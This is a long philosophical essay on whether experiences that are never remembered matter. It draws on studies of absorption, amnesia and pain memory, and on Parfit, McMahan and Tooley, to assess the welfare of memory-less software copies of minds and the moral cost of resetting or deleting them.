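A questionnaire study described in *Toward a Science of Consciousness* (2006) found that drivers who can't remember a stretch of road are mostly experienced and on familiar routes. Practice may let them drive without consciously seeing the road, but a familiar, uneventful road also gives them little to remember. Some drivers say they were conscious of music or a conversation the whole time, so even if they didn't experience the road, they were experiencing something else.

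Daniel Dennett's view of consciousness differs from the usual explanations. He holds that the brain processes many things in parallel and that there is no single point at which something becomes conscious. If he is right, there may be no fact about whether the driver consciously saw the road and then forgot it. He and Kinsbourne made the same argument about the disc that seems to change colour. But the driver's case involves minutes rather than fractions of a second, so it is harder to believe that there is no fact about what he experienced.

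### What higher-order theories make of the driver

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* describes theories on which a mental state is conscious when the mind has another state that represents it. On these theories, a woman consciously sees a red car if she sees the car and also represents herself as seeing it. This second state is like a perception of her own mind in one version and a thought in another. A separate article, *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, notes that Armstrong and William Lycan both defended the perception version.

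A higher-order theory implies that the driver did not consciously see the road if nothing in his mind represented his seeing it. It also rules out any experience he was entirely unaware of having. Philosophers who think that perceiving the world in the right way is enough for experience will say that he could have had experience without being aware of it. Armstrong's example can't decide between the two views, because each side describes the driver as its own theory requires.

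Malach thinks absorption counts against higher-order theories, which make consciousness depend on monitoring one's own mind. If these theories were right, consciousness should weaken as the monitoring stops. But Malach imagines someone so gripped by an action film that she has no sense of herself or of time passing and is certainly not introspecting, and he thinks hardly any experience is more vivid.

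But higher-order theorists don't say that people have to introspect. The philosopher David Rosenthal, who developed the version based on thoughts, holds that these thoughts are normally unconscious. The woman might keep having thoughts that she is seeing a car without noticing any of them. She would be introspecting only if she also became aware of the thoughts.

Malach answers that functional MRI can detect unconscious processes, and that the region for introspection became less active. This is a reasonable test if that region also produces the unconscious thoughts Rosenthal proposes. But those thoughts might come from elsewhere in the prefrontal cortex. Malach accepts that some outer parts of it seem partly specialised for monitoring the mind, and these lie near the areas that became more active in some flow studies. His evidence is therefore strong against the claim that people must introspect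 to have experience, but much weaker against Rosenthal's view.

None of these theories requires lasting memory. The state that represents the seeing has to occur at more or less the same time as the seeing, and both could last less than a second. A non-recording copy could meet this condition if it kept the original's ability to represent its own mind. A past-less copy is a harder case for Rosenthal's version, because a thought such as "I am seeing red" requires some idea of oneself. A copy that kept its general knowledge would probably have such an idea, but one with little beyond its present sensations might not. Critics have raised a similar problem about babies, who plainly seem to feel pain but may not be able to think about their own minds.

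### Asking the driver before he forgets

Researchers could test whether drivers forget what they see by asking them about it during the drive. *Comparing Methods of Detecting Mind Wandering While Driving*, by Barragan, Roberts and colleagues, compares two similar methods. Drivers can report whenever they notice their minds wandering, or an experimenter can interrupt and ask. Drivers who report on themselves will miss episodes they don't notice, so interrupting them is the better method here.

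Suppose a researcher stops people at random moments in a driving simulator and asks the colour of the car they have just steered around. If they answer correctly but can't recall the colour ten minutes later, forgetting explains why they remember nothing at the end of the journey. If they can't answer even when first asked, it becomes more likely that they never consciously saw the colour.

A correct answer wouldn't prove that the driver was conscious of the colour before he was asked. His brain might have registered it unconsciously, and the question might have made him conscious of it. Researchers could compare his brain activity from just before the question with recordings of people who consciously see something or fail to see it. But they would first have to agree on which activity goes with experience and which with preparing an answer, and they don't yet.

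Engineers could improve on this experiment with a software copy. They could save its state just before the question, run it with and without the question, and then restart it from the same state with a different question. Nobody can interrupt a human driver twice at the same moment. The engineers would learn exactly what information the copy had available before anyone asked for it. They still could not tell unnoticed experience from no experience, because the copy could not report an experience it hadn't noticed.

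### Point by point

The table compares an absorbed person with the three copies. It assumes the copies are conscious, since the question is what the missing memory would change.

| | Absorbed person | Non-recording copy | Reset copy | Past-less copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | intact, and full of the task | can be intact | intact | intact only if its makers include it |
| Skill | intact, and improves with practice | has the original's skills but may not improve | intact, and improves until the reset | only if its makers keep procedural memory |
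| Stored past | present but mostly unused | present up to the scan | present, along with the current run | no events, though perhaps general facts |
| Interruption and reflection | can stop and think about her whole life | can stop and think about life before the scan, but soon loses the thread | can stop and think about its past and the current run | can think only about the present and any general facts it has |
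| Later recall | good for a film, poor for a routine drive | none after working memory fades | normal until the reset | none after working memory fades |
| Valence | often pleasant in flow, but not always | can be pleasant or unpleasant, and a mood may outlast its cause | the same as the original's would be | can be pleasant or unpleasant, without a remembered cause |
| Later effects of the episode | on her memory, skill, mood and plans | mostly on other people and the outside world | on the copy until the reset, then only outside it | mostly on other people and the outside world |

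The reset copy matches the absorbed person in almost every respect while it runs, so we learn little new about the copy by comparing them.

Fast picture sorting is the best comparison for the other two copies. Each picture takes a moment and requires no memory of the one before. A copy would have to keep the sorting rule in mind, but otherwise the task needs little more than working memory and some general knowledge. If people have vivid experience while sorting pictures without using their life stories, the lack of a life story is a poor reason to deny experience to a copy doing the same thing.

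Malach's example of an action film fits these copies less well, because a viewer who has stopped thinking about her own past is still constantly using recent memory. The final chase grips her partly because she remembers who is in the car and what they did an hour ago. A non-recording copy might find the same scene loud and exciting, but within a minute or so it would lose track of who was chasing whom.

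### An unused past and a missing past

A person absorbed in a simple task still has her memories. If someone calls her name, she can look up, remember that she has a train to catch and leave. Flow doesn't seem to stop people from noticing such signals. In 2019, Núñez Castellar and colleagues found that people responded about as well to sounds during flow in a video game as they did at other times, although a brain signal linked to their responses came slightly later. A non-recording copy could also look up and remember the original's life, while a past-less copy could look up but would have no past to remember.

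This difference may not affect experience while the task lasts. Suppose that a woman's memory of her grandmother's kitchen has no influence on her brain activity while she sorts pictures. A functionalist would expect her experience during the task to be the same if the memory were missing. What she could do next would be different, and some functionalists would count that as part of her present state. But few would say that the missing memory changed how the pictures looked to her.

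According to integrated information theory, neurons that are silent but able to fire still contribute to experience, because they help determine what the system could do. On that theory, removing the connections that store a person's memories could change what she experiences now, even if she would never have recalled those memories. So a person absorbed in a simple task is strong evidence about what a copy without memories would experience only if unused memories don't affect experience, and theories disagree about that.

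The comparison with absorption also makes experience without memory seem easier to establish than it is. Malach points out that people can describe an absorbing moment only from memory, because they can't introspect while it lasts. We know the film was vivid because viewers remember it. A copy without a past couldn't give such an account afterward, and if an experimenter interrupted it to ask, it would no longer be absorbed.

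The comparison can also mislead people about a copy's experience. Flow is one of the more enjoyable states people know, and losing one's memory doesn't produce it. The flow experiments produced boredom as well as absorption, in blocks as short as 30 seconds. A copy with no memory of its past might be bored doing easy sums, and it could not look forward to finishing them. It might also be frightened, since it wouldn't know where it was or why. Its makers would have to examine how it responded to the task to find out whether it was absorbed, bored or afraid, because its lack of memory would be the same in each case.

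## Does an experience that will never be remembered matter morally?

A copy without a past could be in pain for a minute and soon afterwards keep no trace of the pain. If such a copy has experiences at all, do they still matter morally once it has forgotten them? Philosophers have mostly approached this question by considering surgical operations, some real and some imaginary.

### Paralysed, in pain and made to forget

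Curare, a plant poison, paralyses the muscles but doesn't relieve pain. Doctors once used it as if it were an anaesthetic, and patients complained afterwards that they had felt everything. In *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain*, Dennett (1978) considers adding a drug that erases the memory of the operation. The patient would still feel pain while unable to move, but would wake with no memory of it to report.

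Suppose a hospital offers a choice between this mixture and a true anaesthetic. Both always keep the patient motionless and leave no memory of the operation. Nearly everyone would still choose the true anaesthetic. Its only advantage is in what the patient feels during the operation, so most of us must believe that pain can be bad for someone who neither shows it nor remembers it. The forearm studies suggest that a few real patients have been in roughly this position.

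An anaesthetist told Dennett that when doctors suspected a patient had been awake during surgery, they sometimes gave scopolamine, a drug that disrupts memory, to avoid trouble. It didn't always work, but when it did, the patient forgot a pain that had already happened. Anyone who thinks the patient never suffered has to believe that a drug given after the cut can change whether the cut hurt.

Dennett distrusts everyday beliefs about pain. Patients on morphine often report that a pain is as strong as ever but that they no longer mind it, yet many people think that a pain nobody minds isn't pain. He argues that nothing could satisfy all our ordinary beliefs about pain at once, and that this is why nobody can build a computer that feels it. He thinks that if scientists developed a good theory of pain, a robot could in principle fit it. His doubts about what pain is give no special reason to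 think that it has to leave a memory.

### Parfit's patient

In the mixture case, the patient chooses before the operation. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asks how we would feel if the operation might already be over. A man wakes in hospital and can't remember whether he has had his operation. It is safe but very painful, and doctors make patients forget it afterwards. The nurse knows he is one of two patients, but not which. One suffered for ten hours yesterday, and the other will suffer for one hour later today. While she checks, the man hopes he is the one who suffered for ten hours.

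He hopes for a life that contains nine more hours of pain. Parfit calls the attitude behind this hope the bias towards the future, and he expects most of us to share it.

The man is relieved because the pain is in the past, and he would be relieved even if he remembered it. Parfit describes a second case without amnesia. Here the man remembers suffering yesterday, though not for how long. Either he had five hours of pain and is finished, or he had two hours and will have one more hour today. Parfit thinks most people would again prefer the longer ordeal that is over.

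Parfit imagines learning that he has just spent a month in agony and that his doctors have made him forget it. He would regret the wasted month and might worry that the memories would return, but he would be indifferent to the agony itself. If he learned that such a month was about to begin, he would be extremely distressed. His indifference afterwards is poor evidence that the agony didn't matter, since people are also relieved when pains they remember well are over.

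One defence of the bias is that we can't change the past, so worrying about it is pointless. Parfit answers that prisoners who know they will be tortured this afternoon can't change that either, yet they still dread it. He leaves many readers unsure whether the bias is rational.

In any case, it mainly concerns our own pain. Later in the book, Parfit describes an exile who hears that his dying mother faces months of suffering, and then learns that she has already suffered for those months and died. The correction would not greatly relieve him. Similarly, an engineer who discovers that a deleted copy spent an hour in pain last week can't dismiss that pain just because it is over.

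Parfit also mentions a claim that bears directly on the past-less copy. Some writers hold that a person can rationally ignore future pain if they will have no memories while they suffer and no memory of the suffering later. They consider this "double dose of amnesia" as good as an anaesthetic. Parfit calls the claim controversial and doesn't settle it, because his patient keeps all his memories during the operation and later forgets only the operation. He argues that this later forgetting gives the patient no less reason to be concerned about the pain. Someone who knows he is about to die has reason to care if he learns that his death will be painful, even though he won't remember the pain. A non-recording copy and a reset copy are in much the same position as this dying man.

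A copy with no past does get the double dose. But the claim is about whether I may ignore a stretch of my own life that has no links to the rest, and it doesn't follow that a nurse may ignore the patient who is living through that stretch. Such a copy has no other part of its life from which to ignore the experience, and its makers are in the nurse's position.

### How memory misjudges pain

Experiments on people with healthy memory also distinguish what they felt from what they later think of it. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues asked 32 male students to put a hand in painfully cold water twice.

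1. In the short trial, the student kept one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds.
2. In the long trial, he kept the other hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds and then for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C. Most students still found this unpleasant, but less so.
3. The researchers told him that there would be a third trial and let him choose which of the two to repeat.

The order of the trials varied. Twenty-two of the 32 students (69%) chose to repeat the long trial, as did 24 of 37 people in a second experiment.

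The students had recorded their discomfort during each trial on a scale from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds, the average was 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one. Over the long trial's extra 30 seconds, it fell by about 2.7 points. If it fell evenly, the long trial added half a minute of discomfort at an average level of about 7. Yet most students said afterwards that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall.

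Kahneman and colleagues explain this by a rule that had also fitted their earlier studies. People judge an unpleasant episode largely by its worst and last moments, and its length makes little difference. If we take the reading at 60 seconds as the worst, the average of worst and last is 8.4 for the short trial and about 7.0 for the long one, so the long trial leaves the less unpleasant memory. The rule also fits the eleven students who, unlike the majority, noticed little or no improvement as the water warmed. Six of them chose the short trial and five the long one.

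On average, the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but they made little use of this when they chose.

The same pattern appears in hospitals. In a study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, patients rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. The procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, but their length had no significant effect on how bad patients judged them to be, either right afterwards or a month later.

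In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) then tried to improve patients' memories of the procedure. For a randomly chosen half of 682 patients, the doctor finished by leaving the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before.

| | Usual procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 27 minutes | 28 minutes |
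| Worst pain, out of 10 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Average pain, out of 10 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Pain in the last three minutes, out of 10 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Total discomfort as remembered, out of 10 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The gentler ending left a slightly better memory. The difference in return rates could easily have arisen by chance, and it became statistically significant only when Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for the patients' medical histories and findings. Unlike the cold-water study, the trial doesn't show that patients preferred more pain, because multiplying average pain by average length gives nearly the same total for both procedures, about 100 units for the usual one and 98 for the extended one. Most of the patients had also taken midazolam, a sedative that can impair memory, but the length of the procedure predicted memories just as poorly in patients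 who had taken no drugs.

### The one who feels and the one who remembers

Kahneman and colleagues call the students' choice a mistake, on the principle that adding more pain to the end of an episode can only make it worse. They also doubt that any student would have preferred to keep his hand in the water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds.

The measurements can't establish that principle. They show that ratings made at the time disagree with judgements made afterwards. To conclude that the ratings are right, one must already believe that an episode is as good or bad for someone as its moments are. Kahneman and colleagues come close to admitting this when they ask whether a doctor may add some mild pain to the end of a procedure purely to improve the patient's memory of it. Few patients would agree to this in advance, but patients who had experienced both versions would generally choose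 the longer one. The researchers say it may not be easy to decide which preference should have authority.

A defender of the remembering person could point out that a bad memory can trouble someone for years, much longer than the minute that cold water hurts, and can put them off a test that might save their life. But the students' choice is a weak example of trading extra pain for a better memory, because most of them wrongly believed that the long trial had been less painful overall and less cold at its worst. Nothing they said suggested that they had knowingly made that trade.

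The later effects of a memory can also count without giving the remembering person any special authority. If v(t) is how pleasant or unpleasant a being's experience is at time t, the value of an episode that ends at time T can be written as

∫₀ᵀ v(t) dt + M

where the integral adds up the moments of the episode itself and M stands for all the pleasure and distress that remembering it causes later. Forgetting sets M to zero and leaves the integral as it was. For most traumatic events this is a real benefit, and it is why doctors might want to erase the memory of an operation. It can also be a loss, because a person who forgets a burn learns nothing from it.

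A non-recording copy never forms a settled judgement of what it went through. If only the remembering person counted, nothing that happened to this copy could be good or bad for it, and Dennett's mixture would be as good as an anaesthetic. Few people will accept those conclusions. The cold-water and colonoscopy studies are about how memory distorts past experiences, and they don't suggest that an experience must be remembered to matter.

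### Adding up moments, or satisfying wishes

Hedonists hold that only pleasant and unpleasant experience makes a life go well or badly for the one who lives it. For them, the integral gives the full value of the episode itself, and M adds further moments of pleasant or unpleasant experience, so a minute of pain counts the same whether or not the copy stores it.

Hedonists would count whatever the copy felt, but they would still have to ask how unpleasant the minute was, and memory can affect that indirectly. A woman in a dentist's chair suffers partly because she remembers the last visit and dreads the next few minutes. A copy with no past and no working memory would do neither, but it also could not tell itself that the pain would soon be over or that there was a good reason for it. It is hard to predict whether its pain would be milder or harsher than hers.

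Desire theorists say that what is good for a being is getting what it wants. The past-less copy may have no idea of a next moment, so it may be unable to want pain to stop, which means wanting the next moment to be different from this one. But it could still want the pain not to be occurring now, which requires no thought of the future. The philosopher Chris Heathwood uses this kind of desire to define a pleasant sensation as one that a person wants, for its own sake, to be occurring while it occurs. An unpleasant sensation would be one that they want not to be occurring.

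Parfit's argument that people can have desires about the past independently supports this. A man can want it to be true that he didn't disgrace himself at last night's party. Parfit also denies that someone must be able to act on a desire in order to have it. The Pythagoreans, for example, wanted the square root of two to be a ratio of whole numbers, which nobody could have brought about. He grants that people who could never act at all could not have desires. That might exclude a program that cannot influence anything, but it would not exclude a copy that tries to pull its simulated hand away from a simulated flame.

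Some desire theorists count only wishes about how one's life as a whole should go. A copy without a past might have no such wishes, so on this version its pain would not be bad for it. But newborn babies have no such wishes either, and almost everyone thinks a baby's pain is bad for the baby. This is a good reason to reject the restriction, at least for pain.

### Creatures that have only the present

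In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), the philosopher David Velleman argues that how good a human life is depends on more than the sum of how good its moments are. He compares a life that begins in misery and steadily improves with one that begins well and declines. Most people think the improving life is better, even if both contain the same total well-being. They can care about the order because they see their lives as stories in which later events change the meaning of earlier ones.

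Velleman thinks a cow can be comfortable or in pain now but can't care about the order of its good and bad moments. He also holds that nothing can be good for a creature that is incapable of caring about it. On this view, a cow has only momentary welfare, and so would a copied mind without memories if it had no grasp of its own past and future.

A minute of pain would be bad for such a copy at every instant. Velleman goes further and says that a cow's moments don't add up, by any method, to a total that has value for the cow. If the same is true of the copy, sixty seconds of pain are no worse for it as a whole than one second. This is very hard to accept, because anyone who could switch the pain off after one second would have a strong reason to do so, which is to spare the copy the other 59 seconds. Velleman can reply that each of those seconds would be bad for the copy when it came, but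 that is already enough reason to switch the pain off, whether or not the seconds add up to a total.

Not everyone with severe amnesia resembles Velleman's cow. K.C. still understood time and made sensible choices about future rewards. A copy with no memories of its past that kept this kind of general knowledge might also be able to care about what happened to it next.

Levy and Savulescu (2009), in *Moral significance of phenomenal consciousness*, reach a similar division through a different argument. They discuss a woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state, awake but unaware. When researchers asked her to imagine playing tennis or walking through her house, her brain activity resembled that of healthy people doing the same. Levy and Savulescu argue that how doctors should treat her depends on what kind of consciousness she had, although many people thought the finding had already settled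 the question.

If there was something it was like to be her, she was a moral patient, a being whose welfare others must take into account. Her doctors would have reason to give her painkillers, and perhaps sedatives or antidepressants. But Levy and Savulescu think that the full moral status of a person requires more. A person can think of herself as lasting through time, recall her past, make plans and have preferences about how her life goes. All of this requires information to stay available to her reasoning for a sustained period, so full moral status depends on a sophisticated kind of access consciousness.

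On this view, a past-less copy that could feel pain would be a moral patient but probably not a person. A reset copy would be a person while it ran. A non-recording copy is harder to classify, because it has the original's past and can form preferences about the future but soon forgets them.

K.C. is also a difficult case for Levy and Savulescu. He had no episodic memory, but nobody concluded that he was less than a person. They could answer that he knew the main facts of his life and still had views about it. If that is enough, being a person doesn't require episodic memory, and a copy without it might qualify too. Levy and Savulescu attach a right to life to being a person, so whether a copy is a person matters for whether one may end its run. It doesn't affect whether one may hurt the copy, since they say that causing pain even to an animal needs a good justification.

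### Suffering without an owner

All these views treat pain as bad *for* someone. Śāntideva, an eighth-century Indian Buddhist monk, thought this put too much weight on who is suffering. In the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, a poem about the path to becoming a Buddha, he argues against people who protect only themselves.

1. A person is like a queue or an army. We use one word for many things, but there is no further thing over and above them.
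2. So there is no lasting self to whom a pain belongs.
3. If pains have no owners, there is no basis for preventing "mine" and ignoring "yours".
4. Everyone agrees that some pain calls for relief. All pain therefore calls for relief, simply because it is painful.

Śāntideva also points out that a selfish man tries to avoid tomorrow's pain, although it doesn't hurt him today. If the man says he will be the one who feels it, Śāntideva replies that the one who suffers tomorrow is not the one who acts today.

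This argument doesn't depend on memory, and a copy with no past would be an especially clear case of what Śāntideva thinks is true of everybody. But the argument's last step is weak, because someone who accepts that pains have no owners could conclude that no pain calls for relief, on the grounds that pain is only worth relieving because it is bad for somebody. The scholar Paul Williams makes the more fundamental objection that a pain nobody feels makes no sense. A defender can instead make the more modest claim that a pain needs a subject while it lasts but not one who persists, which is enough for the argument to apply to the copy.

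Thomas Metzinger takes nearly the opposite view of suffering. According to Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, Metzinger believes that experience can occur without anyone experiencing it as their own, and that a being in this state could not suffer, because suffering requires experiencing the pain as *mine*. On some views, such a being would also not be a moral patient.

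If Metzinger is right, a copy with no past could escape suffering by lacking a sense of ownership, but lacking a past would not be enough. Ownership in his sense is a feature of the present experience, close to what Zahavi calls the minimal self, so a copy with no idea who it was might still feel that the pain was happening to it. None of the states without a sense of self that Millière and Newen describe came from memory loss alone.

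### Does experience itself matter so much?

In *Consciousness Ain't All That*, Levy (2024) suspects that philosophers overrate phenomenal consciousness. He starts with a thought experiment that Charles Siewert devised and Uriah Kriegel adapted. God offers you a life in which you achieve everything you want and your thinking works as before, but you never again have any experience. Kriegel finds the offer no better than death. He and others conclude that only a conscious being can have a life that matters to it, and that consciousness gives each of us a dignity that forbids trading us off against one another.

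Levy has several objections.

- Mice are almost certainly conscious. If consciousness alone gave a being this protection, farmers could not put down traps to save a grain store on which people depended.
- Making the protection depend on how rich an experience is would not help, because mantis shrimps have at least twelve kinds of light-detecting cell where we have three, and may for all we know have richer visual experience than ours.
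- Kriegel argues that our experiences give us dignity because they are private. But a thought about giraffes is equally private, whether or not it feels like anything to have it.
- The Greeks of Homer's time prized glory so highly that they might have taken God's offer. Kriegel's reaction to it may reflect his own period and culture.

He concludes that phenomenal consciousness may be enough to give a being some moral value, but that it may not be necessary and may contribute fairly little. Functional abilities, such as thinking and planning, could account for most of a being's moral value.

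The objection about mice will persuade only those who already think that people matter more than mice, as Levy openly does. He also relies partly on introspection. His experiences of music and colour seem rather faint to him, though he admits that this may be unusual or mistaken. He makes an exception for pain, which he says is bad at least in large part because of how it feels. His doubts are therefore compatible with thinking that a copy's pain matters a great deal.

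If abilities matter more than experience, a copy that kept the original's knowledge and plans but couldn't form new memories might deserve moral consideration even if it felt nothing. A copy with no memory of a past and little beyond its present sensations would have much less basis for consideration apart from its feelings.

### One minute of pain and one minute of attention

Suppose a past-less copy spends a minute in pain and, on another occasion, a minute watching a dot move across a screen, which it finds neither pleasant nor unpleasant. In the table, the copy is assumed to be conscious both times.

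| View | The minute of pain | The minute of neutral attention |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | bad for the copy, according to how much it hurts | neither good nor bad |
| Desire theory that counts present wishes | bad if the copy wants the feeling not to be occurring | neither, unless the copy wants something about it |
| Desire theory limited to wishes about one's whole life | not bad for the copy | neither good nor bad |
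| Velleman | bad at each moment, but not as part of a life | neutral at each moment |
| Śāntideva | calls for relief, whoever has it | nothing to relieve |
| Metzinger | suffering only if the copy feels the pain as its own | no suffering |
| Levy and Savulescu | causing it needs a good justification | the copy's welfare counts, but nothing is harming it |
| Levy | bad, largely because of how it feels | the experience adds little |

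Only the desire theory that counts just desires about one's life as a whole implies that the pain doesn't matter at all. The other views differ on why the pain is bad and what must be true of the copy for it to be bad, but the copy doesn't need to remember anything under any of them.

For these two minutes, valence affects the verdicts far more than memory does. If the copy could remember the painful minute for a day, most of the verdicts on that minute would stay the same, though some later distress would also count. Nearly every entry in the right-hand column would change if watching the dot became unpleasant.

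Some philosophers would give the neutral minute more weight. Levy reports that Diane O'Leary thinks a human being who was conscious but had no other mental properties would deserve the same respect as anyone else. Chalmers, in his 2022 book *Reality+*, imagines conscious beings who feel neither pleasure nor displeasure, and thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save time on the way to work. But his beings have goals and intellectual projects, which a copy without a past may lack, so the example is weaker support for giving weight to a neutral minute than it first appears. Even if both are right about the copy's moral status, neither gives a reason to think the minute is bad for it.

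Valence may be hard to detect in a copy. Patients on morphine can report a strong pain that doesn't distress them, and a copy in that state might belong in the right-hand column. Its makers could ask it during the minute, if it had enough working memory to answer, but not afterwards, because it wouldn't remember. They could also watch whether it tried to get away, or simulate the effect of morphine and see which of its responses disappeared. But that comparison would also require running the copy without the drug, which would hurt it if it is conscious.

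## What is lost when a memory-less copy is stopped, reset or run again?

Operators could stop a software copy instantly, without causing it any suffering. If being stopped is still bad for the copy, it must be because it loses a future it would otherwise have had.

Anders Sandberg, who studied the ethics of emulation at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, says in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that death is bad for several connected reasons. It may involve suffering, and it always irreversibly ends experience and identity. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that many moral intuitions rest on assumptions about human nature that need not hold for digital minds. The finality of death seems to be one of these assumptions, because operators could pause or reset a copy instead of deleting it. Only deleting the run and every saved file would leave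 nothing to restart.

Sandberg describes resets as "partial deaths". He imagines an emulation that dies taking a risk and is restored from a backup, without the memories it formed after the backup was made. It may have lost a conversation if the backup is an hour old, or a marriage and a change of religion if it is ten years old. In the ten-year case, the restored version might not get on with the one it replaced.

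### Parfit on what matters in survival

Most people care more about their own future than about a stranger's, and would say this is because the future person will be *them*. Parfit argues that identity can't justify this concern. *Never forget where you came from*, a set of course notes by Moore and Gottlieb, summarises his argument, which relies on two imaginary cases.

In Parfit's Combined Spectrum thought experiment, surgeons replace some proportion of his cells, and his memories and character change to match. The cases range from replacing almost nothing to replacing everything, so that someone quite different wakes up. Parfit thinks that in the middle cases it is an empty question whether the person who wakes is him. We could know everything that had happened and still have no answer, because there is nothing more to find out.

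In Parfit's Branch Line case, a machine scans him on Earth and builds a replica on Mars, but leaves him alive for a few days. The replica isn't Parfit, since he is still on Earth. Yet Parfit thinks he has as much reason to care about the replica's future as he would normally have to care about his own.

He concludes that if anything justifies our special concern, it is *psychological connectedness and continuity*, which he calls Relation R. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, acting on an earlier intention or keeping a trait. It is strong when there are at least half as many links as an ordinary person has from one day to the next. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. A woman of 80 may have few direct links to herself at 8, but she is still continuous with that girl if each day in between was strongly connected to the next.

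Connectedness comes in degrees, so concern for the future might too. On what Parfit calls the Moderate View, Relation R justifies our special concern for ourselves, and on the Extreme View nothing does. On both views, the line between our own future and other people's is less sharp than we normally think.

Moore and Gottlieb reply that identity may be a biological fact that holds up well across the events of real lives, and that a theory covering those events may be all we need. This has some force for human beings, who don't encounter replicas. It helps much less with software, which would be routinely copied and restored.

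Some philosophers think an unbroken stream of experience is enough for survival, even without memories or beliefs. Joseph Gottlieb (2021), in *Persistence Without Personhood*, accepts that such a stream may preserve the same subject but denies that it preserves what matters. He imagines that John dies but his stream of experience continues in an afterlife. There John has no beliefs, desires or intentions, can't form memories, and can't use or report anything he sees or hears. Gottlieb argues that John has no reason for self-interested concern about this future existence.

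Many people would disagree if the afterlife were painful. Gottlieb can answer that the being in the afterlife might still be better or worse off because it is conscious, so others could have reason to spare it pain even if John had no selfish reason to. The case is more extreme than that of a copy that has working memory but no memory of a past, which could at least notice a sound and report it. Still, it suggests that a copy might have experiences worth protecting without having much of a stake in continuing to exist.

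### Weighing a future by the ties to it

The philosopher Jeff McMahan turned this idea into a way of judging how bad a death is. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), he says that the loss depends on how good the future would have been and on how closely the individual, as it is now, is tied to the one who would have enjoyed it. He calls the result a time-relative interest, because its strength can change as the ties change. In the simplest form,

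strength of interest = value of the future good × strength of the ties.

Suppose the future good is worth 50. It counts for 45 if the strength of the ties is 0.9, but only 2.5 if it is 0.05. Two beings could therefore lose the same future and suffer very different losses. These numbers are invented, since nobody has a scale for either quantity.

A reset copy that has been running for a day might have ties of strength 0.9 to its self the next day, as a healthy adult would. A past-less copy might have ties of strength 0.05. Its later self would share its temperament and any general knowledge, but would remember nothing and carry out no plans.

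The non-recording copy could have much stronger ties than the past-less one. It would wake tomorrow with the same childhood memories, the same love for its sister and the same wish to finish a novel, lacking only memories of today. If its ties were 0.7, its loss would be 35.

Under McMahan's formula, operators could not reduce the total loss by wiping a copy's memory before deleting it, because the wipe would itself be a loss. Before the wipe, the copy's interest in its future is worth 45. Afterwards, its ties to that future fall to 0.05 and the interest is worth only 2.5. The wipe therefore takes 42.5 and deletion takes the remaining 2.5, so the total is still 45. Operators could avoid this loss only by building the copy without a past in the first place.

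The account is controversial even when applied to human beings. A newborn has weak ties to the adult it would have become, so the account counts its death as a smaller loss than the death of a 20-year-old, although the newborn loses more years. McMahan accepts this conclusion, but critics treat it as a reason to reject the weighting.

It is also hard to apply to software. As Gottlieb notes, McMahan thinks that even minimal self-interested concern requires the brain regions that produce consciousness to continue physically and functionally. A program restarted on another computer has no such physical continuity. To give software copies any interest in their future, we have to drop this requirement or replace it with something like an unbroken chain of saved states.

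### Who has a right to go on living?

Michael Tooley and Peter Singer draw a sharper line. In *Abortion and Infanticide* (1972), Tooley argued that a being has a serious right to life only if it has the concept of a self that lasts through time and believes that it is such a self. He reasoned that rights protect things a being can want, and that a being can want to go on existing only if it can think of itself as something that could go on.

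Tooley pointed out that this explains why people commonly think it is seriously wrong to torture a newborn kitten for an hour, but much less wrong to kill one painlessly. A kitten can want pain to stop, but it presumably has no idea of its own future. Velleman's view that a cow has only momentary welfare supports the same distinction.

Singer has argued similarly in *Practical Ethics* that if a being is conscious but has no sense of itself over time, the loss caused by killing it painlessly could in principle be made up by creating another with an equally good life. For a copy with no memory of a past, this argument would allow an operator to delete one pleasant run and start another, but not to hurt the copy in either run.

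The most obvious objection concerns newborn babies, who don't think of themselves as lasting either. Tooley accepted that they have no serious right to life, and most people consider this a good reason to reject his condition. One alternative is to consider what a being could become. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) mentions Shelly Kagan's view that a baby's potential raises its moral status.

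They add that potential should mean more than technical possibility, because otherwise a boulder that engineers could turn into a superintelligence would have it too. An AI has more potential if it only needs someone to remove an arbitrary limit. By that standard, a copy whose makers had merely switched off its memory would have considerable potential, more than a copy whose memories were never scanned.

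People with advanced dementia may lose the sense of themselves that Tooley requires. A defender of Tooley can appeal to the wishes these people had when they were well, but this doesn't cover someone who left no wishes. It is also unclear whether a memory-less copy inherits the wishes of the person it came from.

Amnesia alone is less of a problem for Tooley's condition, which requires a concept of oneself but not episodic memory. K.C. had that concept, since he still understood that he had a past and would have a future. Even Clive Wearing thought of himself as someone who had been ill for a long time. People in dreamless sleep also have the concept, although they aren't using it, so a copy paused overnight would meet the condition as well as they do.

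It is less clear whether the concept is any use without experience. Gidney's honours thesis, *The Moral Status of Whole Brain Emulations*, observes that accounts based on self-awareness may or may not require consciousness. A copy that planned for its future but felt nothing could have a right to life only under a version that doesn't require it.

The table applies these views to the three copies, assuming that each is conscious.

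| | Non-recording copy | Reset copy | Past-less copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted loss of a future worth 50, with invented ties | 35 (ties of 0.7) | 45 (ties of 0.9) | 2.5 (ties of 0.05) |
| Sense of itself over time | yes, from the original | yes | only if its general knowledge supplies one |
| What a return to the saved state removes | its mood and the last few seconds of thought | everything it has learned in the run | its mood and the last few seconds of thought |
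| What complete deletion removes | the original's memories and plans, and any future | the same, plus the current run | any future, and what little it carries forward |

A copy that forms no new memories loses almost nothing when it is reset, because it has accumulated almost nothing. But it could lose nearly as much from being deleted as a healthy person would.

### The party nobody will remember

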